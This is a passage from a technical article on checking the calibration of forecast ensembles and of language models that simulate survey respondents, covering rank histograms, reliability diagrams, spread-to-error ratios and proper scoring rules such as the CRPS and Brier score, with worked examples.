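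At Slatina in Romania, the pooled histogram was U-shaped, which is normally a sign of too little spread. But when Bröcker and Bouallègue grouped the days by forecast wind speed, they found the forecasts were too cold on calm days and slightly too warm on windier ones.

The pooled histogram for Beauvais in France looked flat, and a perfect ensemble would show deviations that large 23 percent of the time. Splitting the days by temperature lowered that figure to about 1 percent, apparently because the forecasts were too cold in warm conditions. Splitting them by wind speed showed no clear problem. With six stations and two ways of splitting the data, one result near 1 percent is only moderate evidence, so Slatina is the more convincing case.

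The grouping has to use something known before the outcome, such as the forecast wind speed or a respondent's age. Grouping people by their answers would make even a perfect model fail. In the five-answer example, everyone who gives answer 5 has a PIT between 0.9 and 1 under the true distribution, so a histogram of those people alone would make the model's answers look too low.

Grouping cases by the sampled ensemble can also distort the rank histogram, as *Rank histograms of stratified Monte Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) showed. If a researcher selects cases where nine sampled answers have a high average, some of those averages are high by chance, and the real person's answer will tend to rank low among the sampled ones. Bröcker and Bouallègue avoid this by grouping on the average of all n + 1 values, including the observation, as they did for the days at Beauvais.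 Exact probabilities have no sampling error, so grouping by them doesn't cause this problem. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) groups cases by predicted uncertainty to test whether a model is calibrated both when it is confident and when it isn't.

In a survey, the natural groups are topics and the respondent characteristics that appear in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention party, even a model that reproduces the population perfectly can look biased when Democrats and Republicans are analyzed separately.

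### Chance and dependence

Even a perfect model's histogram has uneven bars. With 500 people and ten bars, each bar should contain 50 people, give or take about 7. With 51 bars, each should contain about 10, give or take 3, so the histogram will look much rougher. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* warns that too many bars encourage readers to over-interpret the histogram, and that merging ranks into too few bars can hide a real problem.

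The usual test of flatness is Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up the following quantity over all the bars:

(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

Suppose 100 people fall into the narrow model's histogram in the proportions above. Each end bar has 30 people where 10 are expected, which adds 40 to the chi-squared statistic. Each of the eight middle bars has 5 people and adds 2.5, for a total of 100. A perfect model's statistic would exceed 16.9 only 5 percent of the time, so 100 people are enough to reject the narrow model. Wilks (2019) compared the chi-squared test with two alternatives and found it generally the most sensitive.

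The test assumes that the cases are independent. If each person answers many questions, as in the book ratings described earlier, the ordinary test will reject good models too often.

Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, simulated the same problem in weather data. They drew forecasts and observations from the same distribution but gave consecutive cases a correlation of 0.7. In one run of 1,000 cases, the histogram had a pronounced slope even though the forecasts were unbiased. For real forecasts, they resampled whole blocks of about three months, just as a survey analyst would resample whole people, and plotted how much each bar varied across the resamples.

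Bröcker and Bouallègue adapted the chi-squared test to dependent forecasts. The adapted test requires estimating how the bars vary together, and with 50 members and three groups there are 153 bars and over 11,000 pairs of bars. To reduce this number, they summarized each histogram with two numbers, one for its slope and one for how U-shaped it is. This makes the test somewhat less able to detect other shapes, but several hundred days of data are enough to run it.

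Reusing one model sample for everyone creates a different kind of dependence. Suppose a researcher draws nine values of a continuous quantity from a perfect model, then ranks thousands of people against those same nine. On average, 10 percent of people should fall below the lowest value, but the actual share depends on where that value happened to fall, and its standard deviation across draws is 9 percentage points. Adding more people doesn't remove this variation. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (2026) shows that ordinary uniformity tests no longer apply here, because the researcher is comparing two finite samples. Drawing a new ensemble for each person or using the model's exact probabilities avoids the problem.

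A flat histogram also doesn't show whether the model reproduces the dependence between cases. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) therefore tests uniformity separately from independence over time. A simulated population could have a flat histogram on every question even if each simulated person's opinions were far more consistent than a real person's.

### Reliability diagrams

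Yes-or-no answers leave little to rank, so forecasters use a reliability diagram for them. They group the cases by predicted probability and plot how often the event happened in each group against the group's average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If people say yes 70 percent of the time when the model predicts 90 percent, and 30 percent when it predicts 10 percent, the model is overconfident.

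The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap between the predictions and the observed shares, with each group weighted by its number of cases. In the example, both gaps are 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.20. As with rank histograms, a model can score well without being informative. If 37 percent of people earn more than $50,000, a model that predicts 37 percent for everyone has an ECE of zero.

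*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applied this test to 17 models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten facts recorded in a US Census Bureau survey. Those facts don't fully determine income, so a good model should often assign neither answer a probability near 100%. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities for the two answers over both orders of the options and compared them with the real incomes of 160,000 people.

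All the language models were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a standard logistic regression trained on data from 1.5 million other people. Base models overstated the uncertainty, giving most people probabilities near 50 percent, while instruction-tuned models understated it and often gave probabilities near 0 or 100 percent.

Cruz and colleagues measured this by subtracting a model's accuracy from its average confidence in the answer it favored. For Llama 3 70B, the difference was −0.07 before instruction tuning and +0.22 after. Tuning made the model more confident, but both versions ranked people by their chance of a high income equally well. When the researchers included fewer facts in the prompt, Mixtral 8x7B made less confident predictions, but its tuned version still gave much more extreme probabilities than its base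 version.

Asking the tuned models to state a probability in words usually improved their calibration. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, although Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. The models became slightly worse at ranking people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated surveys. Models matched the overall spread of answers much better when asked for a distribution than when asked for a single answer, but their distributions usually scored worse than a baseline at predicting individual answers.

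Separate reliability diagrams for different groups can reveal further problems, as stratified rank histograms can. The tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people probabilities of a high income that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian people with the same real chance. Most other models had much smaller differences, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

Later studies also find poor calibration, but not always the same pattern of errors. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a wider range of datasets. The models' curves often lay entirely above or below the diagonal, so their predictions were consistently too low or too high. Making the models less confident wouldn't remove this bias.

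*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) did find overconfidence when GPT-4o predicted the race or ethnicity of Florida voters. The ECE of its answer probabilities was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a standard method based on surnames and census data. A simple classifier trained on labels from a language model had an ECE of 0.03. The labels therefore contained enough information to produce well-calibrated probabilities, even though the model's own probabilities were poorly calibrated. Since GPT-4o and the two models in the 2025 study all date from 2024, these results don't show how well calibrated today's leading models are.

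### Coverage and extremes

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a predicted range. A 90 percent interval should contain the outcome 90 percent of the time. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* shows that coverage can be calculated from PIT values, because a central 90 percent interval contains exactly the outcomes with a PIT between 0.05 and 0.95. The narrow model's central 80 percent interval contains just the middle answer, which only 40 percent of people give.

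Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, measured the coverage of three leading AI weather models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, from 2022 to 2024. The models' intervals were usually too narrow. Coverage also varied by region. GenCast's temperature intervals did better over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM's did better over land. A global average hides these differences, which are failures of calibration because location is known in advance.

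On extreme days, when the temperature or precipitation exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date, all three models had worse coverage than they did overall. A correction that widened the intervals after each miss and narrowed them slightly after each success brought average coverage almost exactly to its target. Coverage of the extremes improved but remained too low, especially for precipitation.

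Average coverage can look perfect despite such failures because extremes are rare. If 5 percent of days are extreme and the intervals cover only 40 percent of them, 92.6 percent coverage on the other days brings the total to 90 percent.

However, Asch and colleagues chose the extreme days by their outcomes, and even perfect forecasts have lower coverage on days chosen this way. In the earlier example, each day's temperature has a variance of 1 around a center that also has a variance of 1. The ideal forecaster's 90 percent intervals then contain only about 60 percent of the outcomes in the top 5 percent. Some of the shortfall on extreme days is therefore unavoidable, and the coverage figures alone don't show how much comes from errors in the models.

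*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that judging forecasts only after disasters rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the prediction instead. To test forecasts of extreme heat, researchers would collect the days on which the model gave, say, a 10 to 20 percent chance of passing a temperature threshold, and count how many did.

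The same method works for rare human behavior. In the five-answer example, researchers can treat "answer 1 or 5" as a yes-or-no event and group contexts by the probability the model assigned to it. The narrow model would fail this test because it never gives either answer.

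## Comparing spread with error

A rank histogram uses only the order of the answers, so it doesn't show how far off a model is. Forecasters therefore also compare the variance of the ensemble's members with the squared distance between the members' average and what happens. In a calibrated ensemble, the two are almost equal on average. The comparison needs numerical answers, but only one person's answer per context.

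### Deriving the relation

Suppose people's answers in one context have mean μ and variance σ², and the model draws n answers independently from the same distribution.

1. The variance of the n answers, calculated with the usual divisor of n − 1, is σ² on average.
2. The average of the n answers varies around μ with variance σ²/n.
3. One person's answer varies around μ with variance σ².
4. The person's answer and the model's average are independent, so the variances add. The expected squared distance between them is σ² + σ²/n.

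This gives the relation that forecasters use:

expected squared error = (n + 1)/n × expected ensemble variance

The relation holds in every context, so it also holds on average over contexts with different means and variances. If a perfect model answers the five-answer question nine times, the ensemble variance averages 1.2 and the squared error averages 1.33.

The relation holds as long as the real outcome is exchangeable with the ensemble members, even if the members are not fully independent. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, point out that members are independent only for a fixed state of the forecasting system. Across different states they are still exchangeable but are correlated, just as two model answers about a popular policy will both tend to be higher than two about an unpopular one.

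### The spread-to-error ratio

Forecasters usually take square roots and report a ratio:

ratio = √((n + 1)/n) × √(average ensemble variance) ÷ √(average squared error)

A calibrated ensemble has a ratio of 1. The narrow model has an ensemble variance of 0.2 and, with nine answers, an expected squared error of 1.22, so its ratio is 0.43. The modal model's ratio is zero.

The first factor corrects for ensemble size. Without it, a perfect ensemble of 50 would score 0.99, but a perfect ensemble of two would score only 0.82 and look underdispersed. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) makes the same correction by multiplying the squared error by n/(n + 1). Some software divides by n when calculating the variance, in which case the factor has to be √((n + 1)/(n − 1)), as in Roberts and Leutbecher's *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*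 (2024).

Researchers should average spread and error over many contexts before computing the ratio between them, because a single person's answer can fall close to the average of a very wide ensemble by luck. For the same reason, the contexts with the largest spread need not have the largest errors. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that spread and error need not be highly correlated even for a perfect ensemble, and that the correlation should be higher where spread varies more from day to day.

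A ratio below 1 can come from bias as well as from too little spread. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a paper on forecasting river flow, explains that an error shared by every member adds its square to the squared error but nothing to the spread, because it cancels out when one member is subtracted from another. In *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators*, Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) read a ratio below 1 as a sign of either problem. Their simulators of fluid flow had ratios from 0.61 to 1.62.

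The model in the discussion of rank histograms that swapped the answer distributions of two questions has this problem. Its variance is correct on both questions, at 1.75, but its average is 1 point too high on one and 1 point too low on the other. The squared error for a large ensemble is therefore 2.75 and the ratio 0.80. The overall bias is zero, so subtracting it wouldn't help. Researchers would have to subtract the bias separately for each question, which requires answers from several people per question.

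Subtracting a bias estimated from only a few people makes the remaining error too small. With five people per question, the squared error is a fifth too small on average, which makes the ratio of spread to error about 12 percent too high. Multiplying the squared error by 5/4 corrects this. Roberts and Leutbecher found that ratios based on five years of past weather forecasts could vary by 12 percent in either direction, depending on how forecasters calculated the averages they subtracted.

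Forecasters also subtract the variance of measurement errors from the squared error. Researchers can likewise subtract the variance of any temporary noise in people's answers that the model isn't supposed to reproduce.

### How a model can pass and still be wrong

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that equal spread and error don't establish calibration, even without bias. They give three conditions, all of which concern answers pooled over many contexts:

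1. The model's answers and the real outcomes have the same mean.
2. They have the same variance.
3. The correlation between two members (r) equals the correlation between a member and the real outcome (R).

The correlations are computed across contexts. If r is high, two members that forecast the same day tend to be on the same side of the long-run average.

An ensemble that meets these conditions is exchangeable with reality "up to second order", meaning that its members are indistinguishable from reality in their means, variances and correlations. Its distribution can still have the wrong shape. A model that chose the five answers 15, 0, 70, 0 and 15 percent of the time would match the human mean and variance but would never give answers 2 and 4, which together make up 40 percent of human answers.

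Let s² be the variance of the model's pooled answers and t² that of people's. If the means are equal and the ensemble is large, Dirkson and Buehner's formulas become:

ensemble variance = s² × (1 − r)

squared error = t² + r × s² − 2 × R × s × t

The first formula holds because r is the share of the model's variance that lies between contexts, which leaves 1 − r within them. The two formulas give the same number when s = t and r = R, but they can also do so when neither condition holds.

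Suppose r is 0.5, R is 5/12, and the pooled variance is 1 for people and 1.44 for the model, so the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2.

ensemble variance = 1.44 × 0.5 = 0.72

squared error = 1 + 0.72 − 2 × 5/12 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.72

For a finite ensemble, the squared error rises by 0.72/n, and the size correction removes this increase. The ratio is exactly 1, even though the model's pooled variance is 44 percent too high and r is larger than R.

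The model passes because two errors cancel. It exaggerates the differences between contexts. If all the quantities follow bell curves, people's average is only about 0.69 points above the overall mean in contexts where the model's average is 1 point above it. Where the model's average is close to the overall mean, its variance of 0.72 is larger than the expected squared error of 0.65. Where its average is two standard deviations from it, the expected squared error is 0.92, so the same variance is too small. The rank histogram is also flat, yet the model gives answers above the human 95th percentile about 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for people.

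Dirkson and Buehner found similar false passes in simulations of 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each. One system had four times the true pooled variance and another had 0.6 times, yet in both, spread matched error and the rank histogram was flat. When the forecast was far from normal, the outcome tended to fall among the least extreme members of the high-variance system and among the most extreme members of the low-variance one.

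Reliability diagrams showed the flaws in both systems, most clearly for extreme events. Diagrams for above-average outcomes showed less because they depended only on whether r equaled R. Stretching all the answers away from the average doesn't move any of them from one side of it to the other. A test of simulated people should therefore include rare answers as well as which side of the scale the simulated people favor.

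The same thing can happen in operational forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner examined two months of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's 20-member global ensemble. In a large area of the southeastern United States, the forecasts' pooled variance was usually much too high, yet spread matched error once they removed the average bias. The rank histogram was also roughly flat, but the forecasts still gave too high a probability to temperatures above the 95th percentile.

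The proposed replacement, the mean-variance-predictability decomposition, gives the difference in pooled mean, the difference in pooled variance, and r − R separately, so the errors can no longer cancel. In the worked example, these differences are 0, 0.44 and 0.08.

### When adjusting the spread makes things worse

A developer who sees a low ratio may respond by making the model's answers more varied. Dirkson and Buehner give a case where this would be wrong because the pooled standard deviation is already twice what it should be. In their case, r and R are both 0.9. With a true variance of 1, the ensemble variance is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the squared error is 1, so the ratio is √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The rank histogram is U-shaped, as it would be for an underdispersed ensemble.

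The right correction is to halve every member's distance from the long-run average. This reduces both the ensemble variance and the squared error to 0.1, and all three conditions then hold. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 would also bring the ratio to 1, but it would leave the squared error at 1 and raise the pooled variance from 4 to 4.6. A simulated population with this fault would exaggerate the differences between groups, and raising the model's temperature setting could produce an acceptable ratio without making those differences more realistic.

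Narrowing a model's answers can also make a correct pooled variance too small. Suppose the model and people both have a pooled variance of 1, r is 0.4 and R is 0.5. The ensemble variance is 0.6 and the squared error is 0.4, so the model looks overdispersed. If a developer only narrows the answers within each context until the ensemble variance matches the squared error, the pooled variance falls to 0.8. The full correction also increases the differences between the model's context averages by 25 percent, which keeps the pooled variance at 1. Dirkson and Buehner found that a spread-to-error ratio above 1 reliably means that spread within contexts should fall, but that other changes may also be needed.

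When R is larger than r, the ensemble's average predicts reality better than it predicts the ensemble's own members. Weather forecasters call this the signal-to-noise paradox. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, studied it in forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European weather. They divided the average's correlation with reality by its correlation with the members. This ratio equals R/r for a large ensemble, and it was about 1.5 for winter conditions averaged over days 16 to 45.

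Part of the apparent paradox came from having too few forecasts. That dataset had only 80 start dates, and some of its daily results had combinations of correlation and variance that are mathematically impossible in a large sample. In a second dataset, with 3,120 start dates but smaller ensembles, the ratio for daily values was about 1. Correlations calculated from a few dozen survey questions could be equally misleading.

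Rescaling an ensemble can still be useful. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) describe an AI weather model whose spread was generally too small. They moved the members farther from the ensemble average, without changing the average, until the ratio was about 1. On a later year of data, this flattened the rank histograms and improved a standard score for probabilistic forecasts by up to 15 percent. But the model remained overconfident where its members differed least, because stretching small differences adds little spread.

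### Applying the conditions to human behavior

Applying these conditions to people is an inference from the theory, not a published finding. For a model of human behavior, r measures how similar two of the model's answers to the same prompt are, compared with answers to different prompts. R measures how strongly a model's answer correlates with a person's answer in the same context. When several people answer each question, researchers can also calculate H, the correlation between two people's answers in the same context, which has no observable equivalent in weather forecasting.

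H is useful because a model that always answers with the pooled distribution meets all three of Dirkson and Buehner's conditions, with r = R = 0, but misses every difference that H reflects. (Forecasters would say it has no resolution.)

If the pooled means and variances match and r = R = H, the model's average equals people's average in every context, and its variance within contexts matches people's when averaged over contexts. The table shows this case and five others, all with matching pooled means and variances, large ensembles and H = 0.5.

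| r | R | Spread-to-error ratio | What the pattern means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | The model matches people up to second order |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | It is calibrated but misses many differences between contexts |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.58 | Its answers to one prompt are too alike, and it exaggerates differences between contexts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.62 | It varies as much as people do, but its averages are high and low in mostly the wrong contexts |
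| 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.14 | It gets the direction of differences right but makes them too small, with too much variation within contexts |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 | It reverses the differences, like the sign-biased forecaster |

The ratios of 0.58 and 0.62 are almost the same, but they come from different problems. The model with r = 0.8 needs more varied answers within each context. The model with r = 0.5 and R = 0.1 already has the right amount of variation, but it fails to predict which questions people answer high or low. A weather forecaster would widen that ensemble anyway to cover the uncertainty, but in a simulated population this would create disagreement that doesn't exist among people.

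Researchers can separate these cases by dividing R by √(r × H). The quotient estimates the correlation between the model's context averages and people's. It is 0.95 for the model with r = 0.8 and 0.2 for the model with R = 0.1.

When the pooled variances differ, r and H aren't directly comparable, so researchers should compare the variances within contexts, s² × (1 − r) and t² × (1 − H). If H were 0.5 in the false pass above, the variance within contexts would be 0.5 for people and 0.72 for the model. Researchers could then see from the human data that the model's answers vary too much within contexts, which they couldn't see from the ratio. For answers without a natural order, the rate at which two answers match can replace the correlations.

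The meaning of all three correlations depends on the choice of contexts. If the contexts are different questions, H is high when some questions get much higher answers than others. If they are different personas answering one question, H is the correlation between the answers of two people who share a profile. For personas, H is roughly 0.19 in Suchecki and Florès' results, because their 31 facts explained 19 percent of the variance in human answers. It would be somewhat higher if their regression missed some effects. GPT-5-mini's answers varied so little between runs that its r is about 0.84.

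Some published measures come close to these correlations. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, reports the share of a model's answer variance that depends on which respondent it is simulating, which is essentially r with respondents as the contexts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses a security survey answered by six experts to compare all three kinds of pair (two experts, two runs of one model, and a model with an expert). The experts' answers differed substantially, and the similarity between models and experts was low, in most cases zero. But the study measured how similar the answers were and did not test whether they rose and fell together across contexts, and six people are too few to estimate H precisely.

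If a model imitates one individual, two of its runs should agree about as well as that person's answers on two occasions, so H is the wrong benchmark. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes this comparison for simulated respondents, using a human test–retest reliability of 0.78 pooled from published studies. An r of 0.78 could therefore be right for a simulation of one person but far too high for a simulation of everyone who shares that person's age, sex and party.

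## Proper scoring rules and distances between distributions

Rank histograms and spread-to-error ratios help researchers find out what is wrong with a model, but a model can pass both and still have the wrong distribution. They are also awkward for deciding which of two flawed models is better, so forecasters use scoring rules for that. A scoring rule calculates a penalty from a predicted distribution and one real outcome, and the model with the lower average penalty is judged better.

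### What makes a score proper

Let G be the true distribution of people's answers to a question, and let S(F, G) be the average penalty for a model that predicts F when the answers come from G. The scoring rule is proper if, for every F and G,

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G)

The score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so any departure from the true distribution increases the expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters couldn't improve by being dishonest.

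Guessing accuracy isn't a proper scoring rule. In the five-answer example, where people choose the answers 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of the time, the modal model scores higher on accuracy than the true distribution does.

The squared difference between a model's average and a person's answer is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. The faithful, uniform, narrow and modal models all have an average of 3, so they all get the same expected penalty of 1.2, which is the variance of the human answers. A model can't lower its expected penalty by giving a false average, but the score doesn't depend on anything else about its distribution.

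### The common scores

The model gives probability f_k to answer k and total probability F_k to answers 1 to k, and the person's answer is y.

- Log score = −ln(f_y)
- Brier score = Σ (f_k − o_k)², where o_k is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others
- Ranked probability score = Σ (F_k − O_k)², where O_k is 1 if y is k or lower and 0 otherwise
- CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx, where F(x) is the model's probability of a value up to x, and O(x) is 1 if y is x or lower and 0 otherwise

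The CRPS is the ranked probability score for a continuous quantity. On a scale with steps of one point, the two scores are identical. For a model that always gives the same value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the person's answer.

Suppose a person gives answer 2. The narrow model's Brier score is 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.46. Its cumulative probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, so its ranked probability score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Averaging over everyone gives these results.

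| Model | Agreement with a random person | Log score | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.26 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Narrow | 0.36 | Infinite | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Modal | 0.40 | Infinite | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Higher agreement and lower scores are better. The faithful model ranks first on all three proper scores and the modal model ranks last (tied with the narrow model on the log score), although the modal model has the highest agreement. The uniform model has the lowest agreement but ranks second on all three scores.

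The log score depends only on the probability the model gave to the person's answer. Developers use it as the penalty when training base models, and Band, Li and colleagues (2024) also used it as a reward in later training in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. If even one person gives answer 1, the narrow model's log score is infinite. That may be too harsh if the model would occasionally have given answer 1 in a larger sample. But a narrow model with 1 percent at each end and 78 percent in the middle would still score 1.94, worse than the uniform model.

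All proper scores rank a perfect model first, but they can rank flawed models differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data won't remove these differences. Suppose 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of people give answers 1 to 5. One model gives answer 1 to nobody and answer 5 to 20 percent, but is otherwise correct. Another gives answer 3 only 20 percent of the time and answers 2 and 4 30 percent each, but is otherwise correct. The first model has the better expected Brier score (0.76 against 0.80, where lower is better) because it misplaces less probability. It has the worse ranked probability score (0.64 against 0.62, where lower is also better) because it moves people from one end of the scale to the other. Researchers should therefore choose a score based on whether the order of the answers matters, and do so before they see the results.

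Scoring only the cases where people gave a rare answer distorts the scores, just as choosing cases by their outcome distorts coverage. *Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) recommends keeping every case and summing the squared differences only above a chosen threshold. For the top of the five-point scale, this means using (F₄ − O₄)² alone, which tests how well the model predicts whether a person will give answer 5.

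### Scoring a few sampled answers

When researchers have only m sampled answers x₁ to x_m, they can calculate the CRPS from distances:

CRPS = (average distance from the samples to y) − (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all i and j) ÷ (2m²)

The second part compensates for variety in the model's answers, since varied answers naturally include some that are far from y. Suppose a model answers 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the person answers 5. The model's answers are an average distance of 2 from 5. The distances between the model's own answers add up to 12, counting each pair in both directions, so the CRPS is 2 − 12/32 = 1.625.

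This formula subtracts too little for variety among the answers, because the sum over all i and j includes each answer's distance from itself, which is always zero. The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing the sum by 2m(m − 1), which makes the score in this example 2 − 12/24 = 1.5.

The correction matters a lot for small samples. The next table gives the expected uncorrected CRPS in the five-answer example.

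| Model | 2 samples | 5 samples | 20 samples | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Uniform | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Narrow | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Modal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With two samples, the narrow and modal models both score better than the faithful one, and the narrow model still does with three or four. The expected fair CRPS equals the value in the last column for two or more samples.

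In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), Ferro defines a score as fair if its expected value is best when the model's samples come from the same distribution as the outcome. He shows that the usual Brier score is not fair. If an event has a 25 percent chance of happening, the model with the best expected score gives it a probability of 0 with two ensemble members, 17 percent with four and 21 percent with eight. Even 50 members can be too few for rare events. In his 2017 lecture, Ferro gives the example of an event that happens 1 percent of the time, which the 50-member ensemble with the best expected score never predicts. A simulated population scored this way would do best by leaving out every opinion that only one person in a hundred holds.

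The fair Brier score for a yes-or-no event subtracts z(1 − z)/(m − 1) from the usual Brier score, where m is the number of samples in the ensemble and z is the share of them that predict the event. It estimates the score of an infinitely large ensemble, so researchers can compare a model they sampled ten times with one they sampled fifty times. They need at least two samples per context, because Ferro proves that no useful fair score exists for a single sample.

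These corrections assume that the samples are independent, so they don't work for answers that a model writes in a single sequence. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes an AI weather model, uses the uncorrected CRPS because the ensemble members are not independent draws and because users receive a finite ensemble, not an infinite one. With around 50 members, the difference between the corrected and uncorrected scores is small.

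If every sample but one equals the person's answer, the fair CRPS is zero regardless of the last sample's value. This doesn't harm comparisons on average, but it can cause problems when developers train a model on the score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) therefore introduced an "almost fair" score, which mixes in a little of the uncorrected CRPS, and *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) uses the same mixture.

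The log score is harder to apply to samples than the CRPS. For a continuous quantity, a set of samples has no probability density, so researchers have to assume a shape for the distribution first, according to *Ensemble forecasts*, the documentation of the scoringrules software library. They often fit a bell curve to the samples. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that the resulting score favors ensembles with too much spread, the opposite of the bias in the uncorrected CRPS.

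### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average score doesn't reveal why a model did badly. Forecasters therefore split it into three parts:

average score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, researchers group all the contexts in which the model made the same prediction. Calibration error measures how far the prediction is from what people in each group did. Resolution measures how far people's behavior in each group is from the pooled distribution, so it is large when the model's predictions separate contexts in which people behave differently. Uncertainty is the score of a model that always predicts the pooled distribution, so it depends only on the people. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits this way.

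In the earlier question with two options, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another prefer option A. The table uses the Brier score for option A alone, (f − o)², which is half the sum over both options.

| Model's probability of A in the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (faithful) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% (pooled) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
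| 100% and 0% (majority answer only) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 80% (reversed) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The pooled model is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Like the climatological forecaster, it would pass a test based on a rank histogram or a reliability diagram, but its lack of resolution gives it a worse score than the faithful model.

But the model that always gives each group's majority answer also beats the pooled model, even though the members of each simulated group never disagree. Under the Brier score, it gains more from correctly identifying which group prefers A than it loses from overconfidence. Beating the pooled model is therefore not evidence of realistic variety, and researchers need to check the calibration error separately.

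The reversed model has as much resolution as the faithful one, because its predictions still separate the two groups. Swapping its two predictions would make it perfect. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves more generally that adjusting a model's predictions can remove the calibration error, but leaves the rest of the score unchanged if the adjustment uses only those predictions. No such adjustment could help the pooled model, because it makes the same prediction for both groups.

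In real data, a model may never make the same prediction twice. Researchers can then group similar predictions into bins, but Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that careless binning biases the parts of the score. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) avoids bins by assuming that higher predictions should go with higher outcomes. Its method also guarantees that none of the parts is negative.

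Uncertainty differs between surveys, so raw scores from different surveys aren't comparable. The usual remedy is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's score ÷ pooled model's score)

In the table, the majority model has a skill of 0.20 and the faithful model only 0.36. A skill of 1 would require predicting every individual's answer with certainty, which no distribution can do when people disagree.

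The choice of pooled distribution can also inflate skill. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, caution against pooling places or seasons with different climates. In a survey, suppose 90 percent of people nationally say yes to one question and 10 percent to another. A model that predicts these national percentages for everyone scores 0.09. Compared with the 50 percent average over both questions, its skill is 0.64, even if it ignores the personas. To test whether a model makes good use of personas, researchers should compare it with the national distribution for each question, which would make this model's skill zero.

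### From one person to many

Even the faithful model has a Brier score of 0.74 in the five-answer example. This is the part of the penalty that comes from disagreement among people, and statisticians call it the entropy of the score. With one person per context, researchers can't tell how much of a model's penalty is entropy. With many people per context they can estimate it and subtract it. The remainder is called the divergence:

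d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G)

For a strictly proper score, the divergence is zero if the model's distribution equals the human distribution and positive otherwise. For the Brier score, the divergence is the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities. For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ g_k × ln(g_k/f_k), where g_k is the share of people who give answer k and f_k is the model's probability of that answer.

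To derive the divergence of the CRPS, let X and X′ be two independent answers from the model, and Y and Y′ two independent answers from people.

1. With exact probabilities, the CRPS for one person's answer y is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where E stands for the average.
2. Averaging over people gives S(F, G) = E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′|.
3. If the model is perfect, X has the same distribution as Y, so S(G, G) = ½E|Y − Y′|.
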